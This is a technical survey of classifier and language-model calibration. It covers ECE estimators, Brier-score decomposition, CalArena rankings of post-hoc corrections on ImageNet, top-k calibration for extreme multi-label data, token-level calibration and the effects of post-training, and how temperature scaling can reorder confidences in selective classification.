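Estimating full calibration with bins requires dividing up the space of predicted vectors, and the number of bins grows exponentially with the number of classes, K.

*A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) divides this space into $m^{K-1}$ pieces of equal volume, so a larger $m$ gives smaller pieces. Even with $m=2$, there are 4 pieces for 3 classes, 512 for 10 classes and about $6\times10^{29}$ for 100 classes. For 1,000 classes, the number of pieces has 301 digits.

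Their estimator removes the upward bias from noise. For each image in a bin, it subtracts the predicted probability from the outcome (1 or 0), then averages the products of these differences over all pairs of different images. If the bin is perfectly calibrated, these products average zero. The usual method squares the average difference, which also multiplies each image's difference by itself, and those squares are never negative.

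In the first section's worked example, the four most confident predictions had confidences of 0.95, 0.92, 0.90 and 0.87, and only the one at 0.90 was wrong. Subtracting each confidence from 1 if the prediction was correct and from 0 if it was wrong gives differences of 0.05, 0.08, −0.90 and 0.13. Four predictions with one mistake give no evidence of miscalibration, but the square of their average difference is 0.026, which suggests a gap of 16 points. The average product over pairs of different predictions is −0.036, which does not suggest a gap.

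Sun and colleagues also give a confidence interval for the calibration error, which requires two conditions on the bins. There must be few enough of them that each receives a growing number of examples, and they must be small enough that the gap hardly varies within one. For full calibration with $n$ examples, this means

$$n^{1/(4s)}\ll m\ll n^{1/(K-1)}$$

where $s$ is at most 1 and describes how smoothly the gap changes with the prediction. Such an $m$ exists only if $K-1$ is less than $4s$, so the guarantee covers at most four classes. The same method can check only the $k$ largest probabilities, and then it covers the top three at most, whatever K is. These conditions are sufficient for the guarantee, and they don't prove that every other method must fail with more classes.

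The interval is useful for ordinary confidence calibration too. An ECE estimate is almost never exactly zero, but if the interval includes zero, the data cannot distinguish the model from a calibrated one. Many studies get their error bars from the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the test set. In simulations by Sun and colleagues, bootstrap intervals contained the true error less often than they should, especially when that error was small.

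*Sample-efficient Multiclass Calibration under ℓp Error* (2025) gives an algorithm for correcting a model that rounds each predicted vector, groups inputs with the same rounded vector, and repeatedly corrects the groups and classes with large errors. If merging two groups could add up their estimation errors, the algorithm estimates the merged group's error again. The number of examples it needs grows only polynomially for every $p>1$, where $p$ sets how the measure combines the errors of the groups. The result does not cover $p=1$, which is the ECE of the full vector.

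The choice of $p$ matters a lot when there are many groups. Suppose a total error of 0.1 is spread equally over 10,000 combinations of group and class, so each contributes 0.00001. With $p=1$, the measure is the sum of these contributions, which is 0.1. With $p=2$, it is the square root of the sum of their squares, which is 0.001. The guarantee is therefore easier to reach partly because thinly spread errors barely count when $p=2$, and with 1,000 classes there are many ways to spread them.

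### Calibration error and refinement error

The Brier score avoids bins altogether. It needs only the predicted vector $f(X)$ and the label, which we write as a vector $Y$ with a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. Let $C$ be the true class frequencies among all inputs that receive the same vector. The expected score then splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\|f(X)-Y\|^2=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\|f(X)-C\|^2}_{\text{calibration error}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[1-\|C\|^2\bigr]}_{\text{refinement error}}$$

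The calibration error is the squared distance between the vector of predicted probabilities and the true class frequencies. The refinement error is the uncertainty about the class that remains once the predicted vector is known. It is zero if each vector always occurs with the same class. Every proper score splits into these two parts, though the log loss measures both differently.

The three-class example from the first section, with two equally common kinds of input, shows how the parts work. The second row is a constant predictor, which always outputs the overall class frequencies. The third outputs the true class frequencies for each kind of input.

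| Output | Vector for input a | Vector for input b | ECE | Calibration error | Refinement error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| Constant predictor | 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| True frequencies | 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.0, 1.0, 0.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

The ECE is zero for all three, so it cannot rank them. The constant predictor is even fully calibrated, although it gives the same prediction for a and b. On ImageNet, a constant predictor would give every class a probability of 0.1% and be right 0.1% of the time. Berta and colleagues use this kind of predictor to argue that calibration error alone is a misleading way to judge a correction.

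A post-hoc correction cannot reduce the refinement error, because its only input is the vector. If it maps two different vectors to the same output, it merges two groups of inputs, and the class frequencies of the merged group are an average of the originals. Averaging makes the frequencies less extreme and raises the refinement error, from 0.32 to 0.46 in the example. If the correction always maps different vectors to different outputs, as temperature scaling does, the refinement error stays the same.

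When the Brier score falls after a correction, the calibration error must have fallen by at least as much. If the correction also destroys information, the score includes the resulting increase in refinement error. Berta and colleagues call the drop in a proper score the post-hoc improvement and use it to rank methods. This works for comparing corrections of one network but not for comparing the calibration of different networks, since one network can have a lower Brier score just because its refinement error is lower.

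A correction can raise accuracy without reducing the refinement error. If a network always gives "wolf" too much probability and "husky" too little, this bias is part of the calibration error of the full probability vector, and removing it can correct some wrong predictions. This is how vector scaling improved the accuracy of the CLIP models on ImageNet.

### An estimate without bins

Under this split, calibration error equals the current Brier score minus the lowest score that any correction of the same vectors could reach. V-ECE estimates this difference by fitting a correction on part of the test data, measuring the improvement on the rest, and repeating until every example has been used for measurement once. An imperfect correction achieves only some of the possible improvement, so on average the estimate is never above the true error. The binned ECE tends to be too high.

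Berta and colleagues extend the idea to the average absolute gap, which no ordinary proper score can express. Here the fitted correction only has to move the prediction in the right direction, up or down, towards the true frequency. Suppose a two-class model predicts 80% for a group of inputs, the true frequency is 75%, and the fitted correction returns 60%. V-ECE uses only the direction of the correction, which is downwards, so it averages the prediction minus the outcome on held-out examples. The result is 5 points on average, which is the true gap, even though the fitted correction is 15 points too low.

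To test the method, the researchers took real classifiers' predictions on tabular data and used a separate model to learn how often each class occurred with each predicted vector. They then drew new labels from these learned frequencies, so they knew the true calibration error exactly. On 168 multiclass classifiers, V-ECE was the most accurate of five estimators. It typically recovered 72% of the absolute error but only 30% of the squared error, which depends on the size of the correction as well as its direction. It overestimated the error in 5% to 10% of trials, compared with 99% for an older method based on smoothing.

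These datasets had 3 to 26 classes. With 1,000 classes, the fitted correction would suffer from the same shortage of examples per class as the calibrators it is used to evaluate. A low estimate could then mean either that the network is well calibrated or that V-ECE's fitted correction is poor. Ranking corrections by their Brier scores is easier because it doesn't require knowing how much error is left.

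### The rankings in CalArena

Berta and colleagues applied this ranking to nearly 2,000 experiments, each with one trained model on one dataset. Most use tabular data, and only eight use ImageNet. The next table gives the average improvement on those eight. The Brier score and log loss are multiplied by 100, the ECE and accuracy are in percentage points, and a negative number means the correction made that measure worse.

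| Correction | Brier score × 100 | Log loss × 100 | ECE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble temperature scaling (ETS) | +0.42 | +2.57 | +3.84 | 0.00 |
| Structured vector scaling | +0.33 | +4.10 | +3.21 | 0.00 |
| Temperature scaling | +0.32 | +4.00 | +3.20 | 0.00 |
| Platt scaling, one-versus-rest | +0.11 | +0.90 | +2.89 | −0.23 |
| Vector scaling | 0.00 | −4.28 | +2.67 | −0.11 |
| Isotonic regression, one-versus-rest | −1.46 | −461.61 | +0.80 | −1.01 |
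| Histogram binning, equal-width bins | −11.04 | −590.18 | −2.90 | −6.02 |
| Histogram binning, equal-mass bins | −65.06 | −305.57 | +2.84 | −73.73 |

Vector scaling achieves more than four fifths of the improvement in ECE that temperature scaling does, but it doesn't improve the Brier score and it worsens the log loss. Isotonic regression also improves the ECE, but it raises the log loss by 4.6 nats because it gives some true classes a probability of zero. Log loss can become infinite in such cases, so the benchmark uses the Brier score as its main measure.

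ETS wins by Brier score and ECE but loses to ordinary temperature scaling by log loss. The loss is odd, because ETS can always reproduce temperature scaling and has only three parameters to fit. If it had minimized log loss on the calibration set, it should do hardly any worse than temperature scaling on the test set. Perhaps the optimization stopped early or favored the Brier score, in which case the ranking depends partly on the software.

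The improvements in Brier score look tiny because the score squares the errors. A probability that is 5 points too high adds 0.0025, or 0.25 on the table's scale, while a 1-point error adds only 0.01 on that scale. The larger error therefore adds 25 times as much to the Brier score, but only five times as much to the ECE. The averages are also uncertain because they come from only eight experiments, and the 95% intervals for the top three methods are about ±0.25. But ETS beat almost every other method on almost every network, so its lead by Brier score is more consistent than these intervals suggest. The difference of 0.01 between temperature scaling and structured vector scaling is negligible.

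Even with the Brier score as the only measure, the order changes from one kind of data to another:

| Correction | Tabular, 65 datasets | Images, up to 200 classes | ImageNet, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | +0.41 | +4.09 | +0.32 |
| ETS | +0.42 | +4.06 | +0.42 |
| Vector scaling | +0.50 | +4.83 | 0.00 |
| Structured vector scaling | +0.52 | +4.80 | +0.33 |
| Structured matrix scaling | +0.63 | +5.17 | – |
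| Isotonic regression, one-versus-rest | +0.45 | +4.16 | −1.46 |

Vector scaling and isotonic regression beat a single temperature in the first two columns but lose to it on ImageNet. The shortage of examples per class on ImageNet may explain this, although the networks and images also differ. Structured matrix scaling has too many parameters to run on ImageNet.

The tabular data show a similar pattern on a much smaller scale. Berta and colleagues compared structured matrix scaling with the best one-versus-rest method, which fits a spline (a smooth curve) for each class. The spline method won more often on datasets with three classes, but the matrix method moved ahead as they added datasets with four, five and six classes.

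Smoothness helped within the one-versus-rest family too. On ImageNet, a variant of isotonic regression that joins the steps with sloping lines lost 0.99, while the standard version lost 1.46. The standard version's steps map different probabilities to the same output, which by the argument above can only raise the refinement error.

All these rankings use each method's default settings, so some methods might rise with tuning.

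### Better ECE with almost no accuracy

Histogram binning with equal-mass bins has by far the worst Brier score and accuracy on ImageNet, yet it improves the ECE almost as much as temperature scaling does. The likely cause is a huge number of ties between classes.

CalArena uses ten bins for each class, and each bin holds a tenth of the calibration images. With 25,000 images, the "husky" calibrator puts the 2,500 images with the highest husky probabilities in its top bin. The whole set contains only about 25 huskies, so at most about 25 of the images in that bin are huskies. The calibrator therefore returns about 1% for every image in the bin, from a clear photo of a husky to a photo of a boat whose original husky probability was 0.02%. A larger calibration set would not help, because the bin would grow in proportion to the number of huskies.

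The same happens for all 1,000 classes. Each class has a tenth of the images in its top bin, so an average image is in the top bin of about 100 classes. Each of these classes gets a probability close to 1%, and the rest get almost nothing. The prediction then depends on small differences in the counts, such as the calibration set happening to contain 27 huskies and 24 wolves. A network with 80% accuracy would have about 6% accuracy after the average loss in CalArena.

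This barely affects the ECE. If the confidence is 1% and the accuracy is 6%, the ECE is 5%, which is lower than that of many uncorrected ImageNet networks. The effect on the Brier score is large, because a vector that gives 1% to each of 100 classes scores 0.99 even if the true class is among them. The constant predictor scores 0.999, so this correction has made a good classifier score almost as badly as a constant predictor.

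Equal-width bins avoid most of the ties, because an image needs a husky probability above 90% to enter the top bin. In CalArena, they lowered accuracy by 6 points. In *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes*, one-versus-rest histogram binning lowered the accuracy of the networks trained on ImageNet labels by only 1.3 to 3.1 points, but each figure is for whichever of the two kinds of bins did better. Methods called "histogram binning" can therefore give very different results.

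### Why binning can also come out best

*Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* reports that histogram binning has the lowest ECE on most ImageNet families when it is used with Top-versus-All (TvA), which corrects only the confidence, with one binary calibrator fitted to whether each prediction was correct, and keeps the original prediction. This does not contradict CalArena, which includes no TvA calibrators and scores the whole probability vector. When each class is binned separately, most bins are spent on probabilities near zero. The probability of "husky", for example, is close to zero on nearly all images, so nine of ten equal-mass bins only separate very small probabilities from each other. TvA bins the confidence instead, which varies much more from image to image, and ten bins can preserve most of that variation.

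The split into two kinds of error also applies to the confidence. One can score the confidence by its squared difference from the outcome, which is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose half the predictions in a bin are right 92% of the time and the other half 98% of the time, and histogram binning gives them all a confidence of 95%. The bin is then perfectly calibrated, but the refinement error rises from 0.0466 to 0.0475 because the two groups can no longer be told apart.

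That increase of 0.0009 in the Brier score is small, but it is larger than the 0.0001 added when every confidence is wrong by 1 point. A method with an ECE of 0.5% can therefore have a worse Brier score than one with an ECE of 1% that keeps more of the differences between predictions.

In *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes*, TvA lowers the Brier score of most methods, so its benefits are not just an artifact of the ECE. The exception is isotonic regression, whose score TvA does not generally improve. Isotonic regression still has the lowest Brier score overall, although histogram binning has the best ECE.

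In CalArena, however, one-versus-rest isotonic regression made the Brier score worse on ImageNet. The results would be consistent if the earlier study scored only the confidence, which is the natural choice for TvA because its binary calibrator returns no other probabilities. Isotonic regression could then do well on the confidence and still make the other 999 probabilities worse, which only CalArena's score would reflect.

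Including TvA in CalArena would require a rule for dividing the remaining probability among the other classes. The simplest rule keeps their proportions, but it can give another class a higher probability than the predicted one. If a network gives three classes 60%, 30% and 10%, and TvA lowers the confidence to 40%, the other two classes become 45% and 15%.

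## Calibration with tens of thousands of labels or more

ImageNet-21K has 10,450 classes, but some text systems have far more labels. An online shop may recommend items from a catalogue of millions, and a language model may pick each word or part of a word from a vocabulary of more than 200,000. In tasks like recommendation, several labels can also be right at once.

### Several correct labels per item

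In extreme multi-label classification, each item can have several labels out of thousands or millions. Eurlex-4K, a collection of legal documents, has 3,956 labels, and the average document has 5.3 of them. A softmax suits such data poorly because its probabilities sum to one, so two labels that certainly apply to a document get 50% each. Most systems therefore compute a separate probability that each label applies.

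Calibration error averaged over all labels is not very informative here. A classifier that gave every label a probability of zero on every document would be off by only 0.13 percentage points on average (5.3 labels per document divided by 3,956 labels). *Labels in Extremes* (Ullah, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Renee, a transformer trained on Eurlex-4K, had a calibration error of 0.05% over all labels but 9.25% over the five highest-ranked labels of each document.

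They propose top-k calibration, which checks only the k labels with the highest probabilities for each item. Among these labels, those with a probability of $p$ should apply in a fraction $p$ of cases. The corresponding error, ECE@k, sorts the selected probabilities from all $N$ items into bins:

$$\text{ECE@}k=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{Nk}\,\bigl|\text{share}(b)-\text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of selected labels in bin $b$, share(b) is the fraction of them that apply, and conf(b) is their average probability. For k = 1, this is the usual ECE of the top prediction.

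Calibrating every label separately does not guarantee top-k calibration. The counterexample from Ullah and colleagues has two equally common items and two labels:

| Item | Label 1, predicted | Label 1, true | Label 2, predicted | Label 2, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| B | 70% | 60% | 40% | 40% |

The classifier always gives label 1 a probability of 70%. Label 1 applies 80% of the time on item A and 60% on item B, which averages to 70%, so it is calibrated. Label 2 is also calibrated, because its probabilities are exactly right. The top label is label 2 on item A, where the error is zero, and label 1 on item B, where the probability is 10 points too high, so ECE@1 is 5%. Label 1's probability is too low on item A, but this no longer offsets the error on item B because ECE@1 counts only the top label. If label 1's true frequencies were swapped, the top prediction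 on item B would be underconfident.

### One correction for all labels

Ullah and colleagues tested nine models on seven datasets. The table shows ECE@5 for six of the models on Eurlex-4K and Amazon-670K, which has 670,091 labels. DiSMEC is a linear model, PLT arranges the labels in a tree so it can skip whole branches, AttentionXML is a recurrent network, and the other three are transformers.

| Model | Eurlex-4K, before | Isotonic | Platt | Amazon-670K, before | Isotonic | Platt |
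|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiSMEC | 32.86% | 0.50% | 1.56% | 17.76% | 0.04% | 2.32% |
| PLT | 9.67% | 0.96% | 1.65% | 19.70% | 0.04% | 6.07% |
| AttentionXML | 10.90% | 0.32% | 5.86% | 16.11% | 0.20% | 8.07% |
| LightXML | 13.28% | 0.26% | 6.99% | 12.86% | 0.05% | 4.17% |
| CascadeXML | 12.76% | 0.43% | 2.71% | 14.54% | 0.04% | 4.68% |
| Renee | 9.25% | 0.59% | 2.68% | 14.94% | 0.05% | 5.19% |

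One-versus-rest isotonic regression performed poorly on ImageNet with 25 examples per class, and Amazon-670K has only four training examples per label. The correction works on Amazon-670K because all labels share one function, which can be fitted to the test set's 765,125 top-five predictions in a few minutes. Because the function is shared and never decreases, it also keeps the labels in the same order, apart from ties. Platt scaling also uses one function for all labels, but its two-parameter curve does not fit these errors as well.

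The corrected errors are suspiciously small. On Amazon-670K, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE@5 of about 0.1% by chance if its predictions were spread evenly over the ten bins, yet most of the corrected models have 0.04% or 0.05%. This is probably because Ullah and colleagues fitted the function on some parts of the test set, applied it to the remaining part, and repeated this for every part. The parts' chance errors largely cancel when combined. The error on new data would probably be somewhat higher, but still far below the original 13% to 20%. The Brier score also improved, from 0.186 to 0.158 for Renee.

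Calibration error does not always increase with the number of labels. Renee's ECE@5 was 3.6% on AmazonCat-13K, which has over three times as many labels as Eurlex-4K but 449 training examples per label, compared with 21. Examples per label can't be the only factor, though, because the error was higher on a dataset with about 3 million labels and 32 examples per label than on Eurlex-4K.

### Errors that cancel between labels

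A shared correction can leave individual labels badly calibrated. If one medical code is overconfident and another is underconfident, their errors can cancel within a bin. *How to Estimate Whether You Have Found Several Needles in a Haystack* (Henning, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) criticizes ECE@k for this reason, and also because no single k suits every item. In MIMIC-III, for example, a set of clinical notes with 8,930 possible codes, the number of codes per note has a standard deviation of 8.

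Their alternative, ECE_ML, uses separate bins for each label. Half the bins cover probabilities of at least 50%, where the classifier assigns the label, and half cover lower ones. All of a label's bins count equally, so the many easy negatives no longer dominate. The estimate is noisy because a bin can hold as few as five predictions. With five predictions at 80%, even a perfectly calibrated label has an average gap of 13 points between the predicted probability and the observed frequency.

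The new measure does not fully solve the problem of rare labels either. Many MIMIC-III codes with 10 to 100 training examples had errors near zero, in some cases because the classifier never assigned them.

The two studies also report different results for focal loss, a training loss that gives less weight to examples the model already gets right with high confidence. On RCV1, a set of news articles with 103 topics, it lowered ECE_ML from 7.8% to 5.4% and slightly improved classification. On Amazon-670K, Ullah and colleagues found that it lowered Renee's ECE@5 from 15.5% to 11.3%, but the share of correct labels among the top five fell from 40.5% to 28.8%. Isotonic regression reduces ECE@5 much further without that drop in correct labels.

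### Checking every token's probability

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, a softmax gives every token in the vocabulary a probability. The usual ECE compares the probability of the most likely token with how often that token comes next in real text. But language models often choose tokens at random according to their probabilities. If the top token has a probability of 30%, the model picks a different one 70% of the time, and the ECE leaves out the probabilities of those other tokens.

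Class-wise ECE would include them, but most tokens are too rare. In a test set of 5,000 sentences, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Full-ECE*, found that 30% of the vocabulary never appeared and another 41% appeared at most ten times. Their measure, Full-ECE, therefore puts the probabilities of all K tokens at all $N$ positions into one shared set of bins:

$$\text{Full-ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{share}(b)-\text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

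Here $n_b$ is the number of token probabilities in bin $b$, and share(b) is the fraction of them whose token came next. Each term in the sum compares the total probability the model gave to tokens in a bin with how often the next token came from that bin.

For example, suppose a model with a 50,000-token vocabulary always gives its top token 60%, spreads the other 40% evenly, and is right half the time. The ECE is 10%. Full-ECE is 20%, because the top token's bin has 10 points too much probability and the lowest bin has 10 points too little. The weights in this formula sum to K, and dividing by K to make them sum to one would shrink the result to 0.0004%. Liu and colleagues also define the measure in terms of a randomly sampled token, a definition that weights each bin by its total probability and would give 6%. Full-ECE values are therefore comparable only if they use the same weights.

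Liu and colleagues call the condition "full calibration", but it is much weaker than calibration of the whole probability vector, because overconfidence on one token can offset underconfidence on another. With ten equal-width bins, all probabilities below 10% fall into the same bin, so Full-ECE cannot show whether a model assigns too much probability to very unlikely tokens and too little to fairly unlikely ones. Its main advantage is that it is less sensitive to the number of bins. As that number varied from 5 to 500, the relative standard deviation of Full-ECE was about 8%, compared with 41% to 45% for class-wise ECE.

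### Base models need little correction

In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) tested 45 public base models (language models trained only to predict text) on recent web pages. They measured top-token ECE for 23 of the models and found values between 0.4% and 1.6%.

They also fitted corrections to the whole vocabulary and measured the improvement in log loss on other texts. A single temperature improved it by about 0.04% at most. Vector scaling and a small neural network, both with penalties, improved it by less than 0.34%. These results show that simple corrections help little, but some tokens may still be miscalibrated. The flexible methods had about 134,000 tokens of text to learn from, so they could learn almost nothing about rare tokens.

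Good calibration on human text also doesn't guarantee good generated text, because during generation the model continues its own earlier output. If each step has a 1% chance of picking an unsuitable token, 63% of 100-token texts contain at least one. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, 2025) studied how such errors accumulate in models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, and found similar rates in larger and smaller models. The standard remedy is to exclude unlikely tokens when sampling, which improves the text but makes it less varied.

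### What post-training changes

Post-training, which trains a base model to follow instructions and give answers people prefer, often makes the model overconfident. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports worse calibration after instruction tuning in every language tested, including languages that were probably absent from the tuning data.

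Reinforcement learning can leave a model poorly calibrated, partly because it rewards good answers, not accurate probabilities. Suppose one answer to a question is right 60% of the time and another 40%. Log loss is lowest when the model gives them probabilities of 60% and 40%. If a right answer earns a reward of 1, choosing between them with those probabilities earns 0.52 on average, while always choosing the first earns 0.60. Training for reward therefore pushes the first answer's probability towards 100%. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) attributes the poor calibration of such models to this sharpening.

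Evidence is mixed on whether supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example answers with log loss, harms calibration. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025, *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*) found that the base and fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B were better calibrated than a version that also had preference training. But Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025, *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*) found that fine-tuning alone made models much worse calibrated on multiple-choice exams. Both results are plausible, because log loss encourages calibration only on data like the training examples, and exam questions can be quite different.

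Huang and colleagues address this with label smoothing, which gives the correct token a target of about 90% instead of 100% during fine-tuning and spreads the rest evenly over the vocabulary. The table shows results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, after fine-tuning on one instruction dataset.

| Model | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, smoothed | ECE, plain | ECE, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 60.0% | 60.3% | 9.6% | 2.8% |
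| LLaMA3-8B | 65.1% | 64.6% | 5.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemma2-2B | 53.3% | 53.1% | 34.1% | 2.0% |

They also argue that label smoothing helps less when a small model has a large vocabulary, because such a model can't become very confident in the first place. If $r$ is the greatest possible length of the logit vector, the confidence is at most about

$$\frac{1}{1+(K-1)e^{-r}}$$

With $r=12$, the limit is 84% for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 39% for one of 256,000. The bound on $r$ grows with the square root of the hidden size (the number of values the model passes to its last layer). Consistent with this, smoothing improved LLaMA3-8B more than the versions with 1 and 3 billion parameters.

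Gemma2-2B does not fit the theory well. It has a small hidden size and a vocabulary of 256,000, yet it had the largest error and gained the most from smoothing. Huang and colleagues point to a cap on its logits, but a cap makes logits smaller, which should limit confidence further under their bound. The bound also depends on the size of the learned weights, so vocabulary and hidden size alone don't determine how confident a model can be.

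### Calibrated tokens and calibrated answers

Several tokens can begin the same answer. Asked for the capital of France, a model might start with "Paris" 40% of the time, "It's" 35% and "The" 25%, and go on to name Paris every time. The model is then 100% confident in its answer even though its most likely first token has a probability of only 40%. Lowering the temperature would raise that token's probability without changing the confidence in the answer.

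To measure a model's confidence in the meaning of its answer, Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each question and grouped those that gave the same answer, often with the help of another language model. They took the largest group's share of the responses as the confidence. In over 650 experiments, base models were nearly always well calibrated by this measure when they answered directly, in a word or a sentence, and model size made little difference.

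They explain this through log loss. If a model is 70% confident in its answers but right only 60% of the time, it could lower its loss by making every wording of its top answer less likely. They prove that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment lowers the loss. Training should find these adjustments if the model can predict, before writing the first token, how likely it is to give each answer.

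A model that reasons step by step often can't predict its answer in advance, and calibration broke down on mathematics problems. Base models became underconfident on grade-school problems. Their most common answer was almost always right, even though many of the 50 samples gave other answers.

### Which corrections remain practical

The next table shows what each method would have to fit for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

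| Method | Numbers to fit | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | Treats all tokens alike |
| Top-token correction | 2 | Keeps the proportions of the other tokens |
| Ensemble temperature scaling | 3 | Treats all tokens alike |
| Isotonic regression on the top k | One shared curve | Ignores lower-ranked labels |
| Vector scaling | 200,000 | Too few examples of rare tokens |
| One-versus-rest | 100,000 separate calibrators | Many tokens have no positive examples |
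| Matrix scaling | 10 billion | More parameters than many language models |

The top-token correction, which Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also tested, changes the highest probability $p$ to $g(p)$ and multiplies the others by $(1-g(p))/(1-p)$, so the sum stays at one. Fitting $g$ requires only the top token's probability and whether that token was correct, so there is no need to store 100,000 numbers per position. On the 45 base models, the correction lowered log loss by at most 0.044%.

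A method can be impractical even if all tokens share one curve. For 100,000 positions of text, pooled isotonic regression over the full vocabulary would have to sort 10 billion probabilities, almost four times as many as on ImageNet-21K, where the software ran out of memory. Using only the five largest probabilities at each position would reduce the number to 500,000.

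## Why better calibration may not improve abstention

A hospital that sends every scan below 90% confidence to a radiologist depends on two separate properties of the confidence scores. The scores should match the classifier's accuracy, as calibration requires, and they should rank wrong predictions below correct ones.

A score can have either property without the other. A network that reports its overall accuracy as its confidence in every prediction is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the hospital choose which scans to review. If another network's confidences are all half as large as they should be, it is badly calibrated, but the hospital can lower the threshold from 90% to 45% and accept the same scans as it would with correct confidences.

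Post-hoc calibration aims to correct the level of a classifier's confidence scores. If a correction keeps the predictions in the same order of confidence, it changes how many pass a fixed threshold, but it can't lower the error rate at a given coverage.

### The risk-coverage curve

A risk-coverage curve plots the selective risk as predictions are accepted one at a time, from most to least confident. The table shows this for eight predictions, two of them wrong. The last column shows the risk under perfect ordering, where both wrong predictions would have the lowest confidence.

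| Confidence | Correct? | Coverage | Selective risk | Risk with perfect ordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | Yes | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.94 | Yes | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.90 | No | 37.5% | 33.3% | 0% |
| 0.85 | Yes | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| 0.78 | Yes | 62.5% | 20% | 0% |
| 0.70 | Yes | 75% | 16.7% | 0% |
| 0.62 | Yes | 87.5% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| 0.44 | No | 100% | 25% | 25% |

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average of the selective risks, 0.168 here. Lower is better, but even perfect ordering has an AURC of 0.049, because coverage eventually includes the network's two errors in eight predictions. The difference, 0.119, is the excess AURC, which removes the part that comes from accuracy alone. On a large test set, perfect ordering has an AURC of $1-a+a\ln a$ for a network with accuracy $a$.

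AUROC is the fraction of pairs of one correct and one wrong prediction in which the correct one has the higher confidence, with ties counting as half. The example has 6 × 2 = 12 such pairs. Two correct predictions rank above the error at 0.90, and all six rank above the error at 0.44, so the AUROC is 8/12, or 66.7%. A random order would give 50% on average, and a perfect order would give 100%.

AURC can change while AUROC stays the same. If the errors were in fifth and sixth place, the AUROC would still be 66.7%, but the AURC would fall from 0.168 to 0.134. Errors near the top raise AURC more, because one error among three accepted predictions is a much higher risk than one among seven. A hospital that plans to automate only the most confident half of its predictions would prefer the second order, which has no errors in that half.

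### When a calibrator changes the predictions

AUROC measures how well confidence scores rank a classifier's correct predictions above its wrong ones. If a calibrator also changes the predicted classes, it can change which predictions are correct, so comparing AUROC before and after calibration can mislead.

Suppose a calibrator leaves all eight confidences unchanged but switches the prediction at 0.62 from the right class to a wrong one. Accuracy falls from 75% to 62.5%, and the selective risk doesn't fall at any coverage. Yet AUROC rises from 66.7% to 80%, because it rewards ranking errors below correct predictions and the new error is near the bottom. The excess AURC also appears to improve, from 0.119 to 0.098, because it subtracts the AURC of a perfect ordering, which is higher for a less accurate network. Only the plain AURC gets worse, rising from 0.168 to 0.201. Conversely, correcting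 the prediction at 0.44 would raise accuracy to 87.5% but lower AUROC to 28.6%.

Something like this probably happened in *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes*. The highest AUROC for the CLIP ViT-B/16 model on ImageNet, 84.57%, comes from a version of Dirichlet calibration whose ECE averages 67.65% over the three CLIP models. An ECE that high is hardly possible unless accuracy collapsed. AUROC compares corrections fairly only when they leave the predicted classes unchanged, as temperature scaling does.

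### How temperature scaling can change the order

Researchers often describe temperature scaling as a correction that can't change which of two inputs has the higher confidence. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, groups it with order-preserving methods, while allowing for rare exceptions. The claim is true for two classes but not for more. To see why, let $d_j$ be the distance from the top logit down to the logit of class $j$. The confidence is then

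$$\hat p(T)=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{j\neq\hat y}e^{-d_j/T}}$$

With two classes, the sum has one term. The input with the larger distance has the higher confidence at every temperature, so the order of the inputs never changes. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) presents a practical case, a benchmark in which language models decide whether to flag a text as unsafe. All six general-purpose models were overconfident, with best temperatures from 2.7 to 9.0. Scaling cut their ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 but left their risk-coverage curves unchanged.

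With more classes, the sum has several terms, and they respond differently to the temperature. For input A below, one class is 2 logits behind the top class, and the others are too far behind to affect the sum noticeably. For input B, all 999 other classes are 9 logits behind the top class.

| Input | Rivals | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, at a distance of 2 | 0.881 | 0.731 |
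| B | 999, at a distance of 9 | 0.890 | 0.083 |

At T = 1, B has slightly higher confidence than A, so a system would accept it first. At T = 2, each of B's other classes is still unlikely, but their combined probability exceeds that of the top class, and B's confidence falls far below A's. The two confidences are equal at $T=7/\ln 999\approx1.014$, so raising the temperature by 1.4% is enough to reverse the order.

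*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) gives a similar example with only three classes. For one input, both rival classes have logits 1 below the top logit. For the other, the rivals' logits are 0.1 and 3 below the top. The first input has higher confidence at T = 1 (57.6% against 51.2%) but lower confidence at T = 3 (41.1% against 42.8%).

They argue that such reversals are very rare, because the confidences of two inputs are equal only at isolated temperatures. But a reversal only requires the crossing point to lie between 1 and the fitted temperature. A and B, for example, have equal confidence at a single temperature, and their order is reversed at every temperature above it. Experiments are therefore needed to determine how often reversals happen.

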